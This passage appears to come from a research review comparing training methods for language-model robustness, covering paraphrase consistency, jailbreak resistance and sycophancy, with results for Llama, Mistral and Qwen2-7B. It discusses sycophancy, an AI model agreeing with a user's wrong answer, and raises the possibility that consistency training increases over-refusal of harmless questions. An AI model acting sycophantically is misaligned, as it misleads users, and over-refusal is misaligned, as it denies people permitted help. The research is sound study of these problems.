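For Llama, the worst-case score rose by 0.6 points, while the score on the original wordings fell by about four points, or roughly four of the 100 requests going from wins to losses. The average across all wordings barely changed, so the loss was mostly on the original wordings. Mistral improved on both measures, so it is hard to say that the method generally trades ordinary performance for robustness.

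Llama's 17-point drop on the easier ARC questions is the largest in the comparison. It is also odd, because Llama's accuracy on the harder ARC questions and its MMLU score each fell by less than a point. Repeating the training would show whether the drop is real.

These models learned from ordinary instructions, not from harmful requests paired with refusals, and Fu and Barez didn't score their refusals. So the experiment doesn't show whether latent adversarial training that makes a model harder to jailbreak also makes its answers to reworded questions more consistent. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this when they gave Qwen2-7B safety training and tested it on both problems. The model refused far more attacks after the training, but its accuracy fell on three of five classification tests.

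Irpan and colleagues applied the same methods to both jailbreaks and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user who suggests a wrong answer. To reduce sycophancy, they trained models to answer multiple-choice questions as if the user had expressed no opinion, then tested them on MMLU. Training on responses and training on hidden states reduced sycophancy about equally well, but training on responses worked better against jailbreaks. Neither method lowered accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions, and training on responses slightly raised it for two of the larger models.

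The sycophancy test resembles adversarial paraphrasing because the prompt changes while the correct answer stays the same, but the test adds an opinion instead of rewording the question. Irpan and colleagues used separate training data for sycophancy and jailbreaks, so their results show that the methods work on both problems, but not that resistance to one brings resistance to the other.

No one appears to have published a test of how training a model to answer reworded questions consistently affects its refusals. The effect is hard to predict. The training might extend the model's most common response to a harmful request, whether a refusal or an answer, to other wordings of that request. It might also increase over-refusal by leading the model to treat harmless questions like harmful ones that use similar words.
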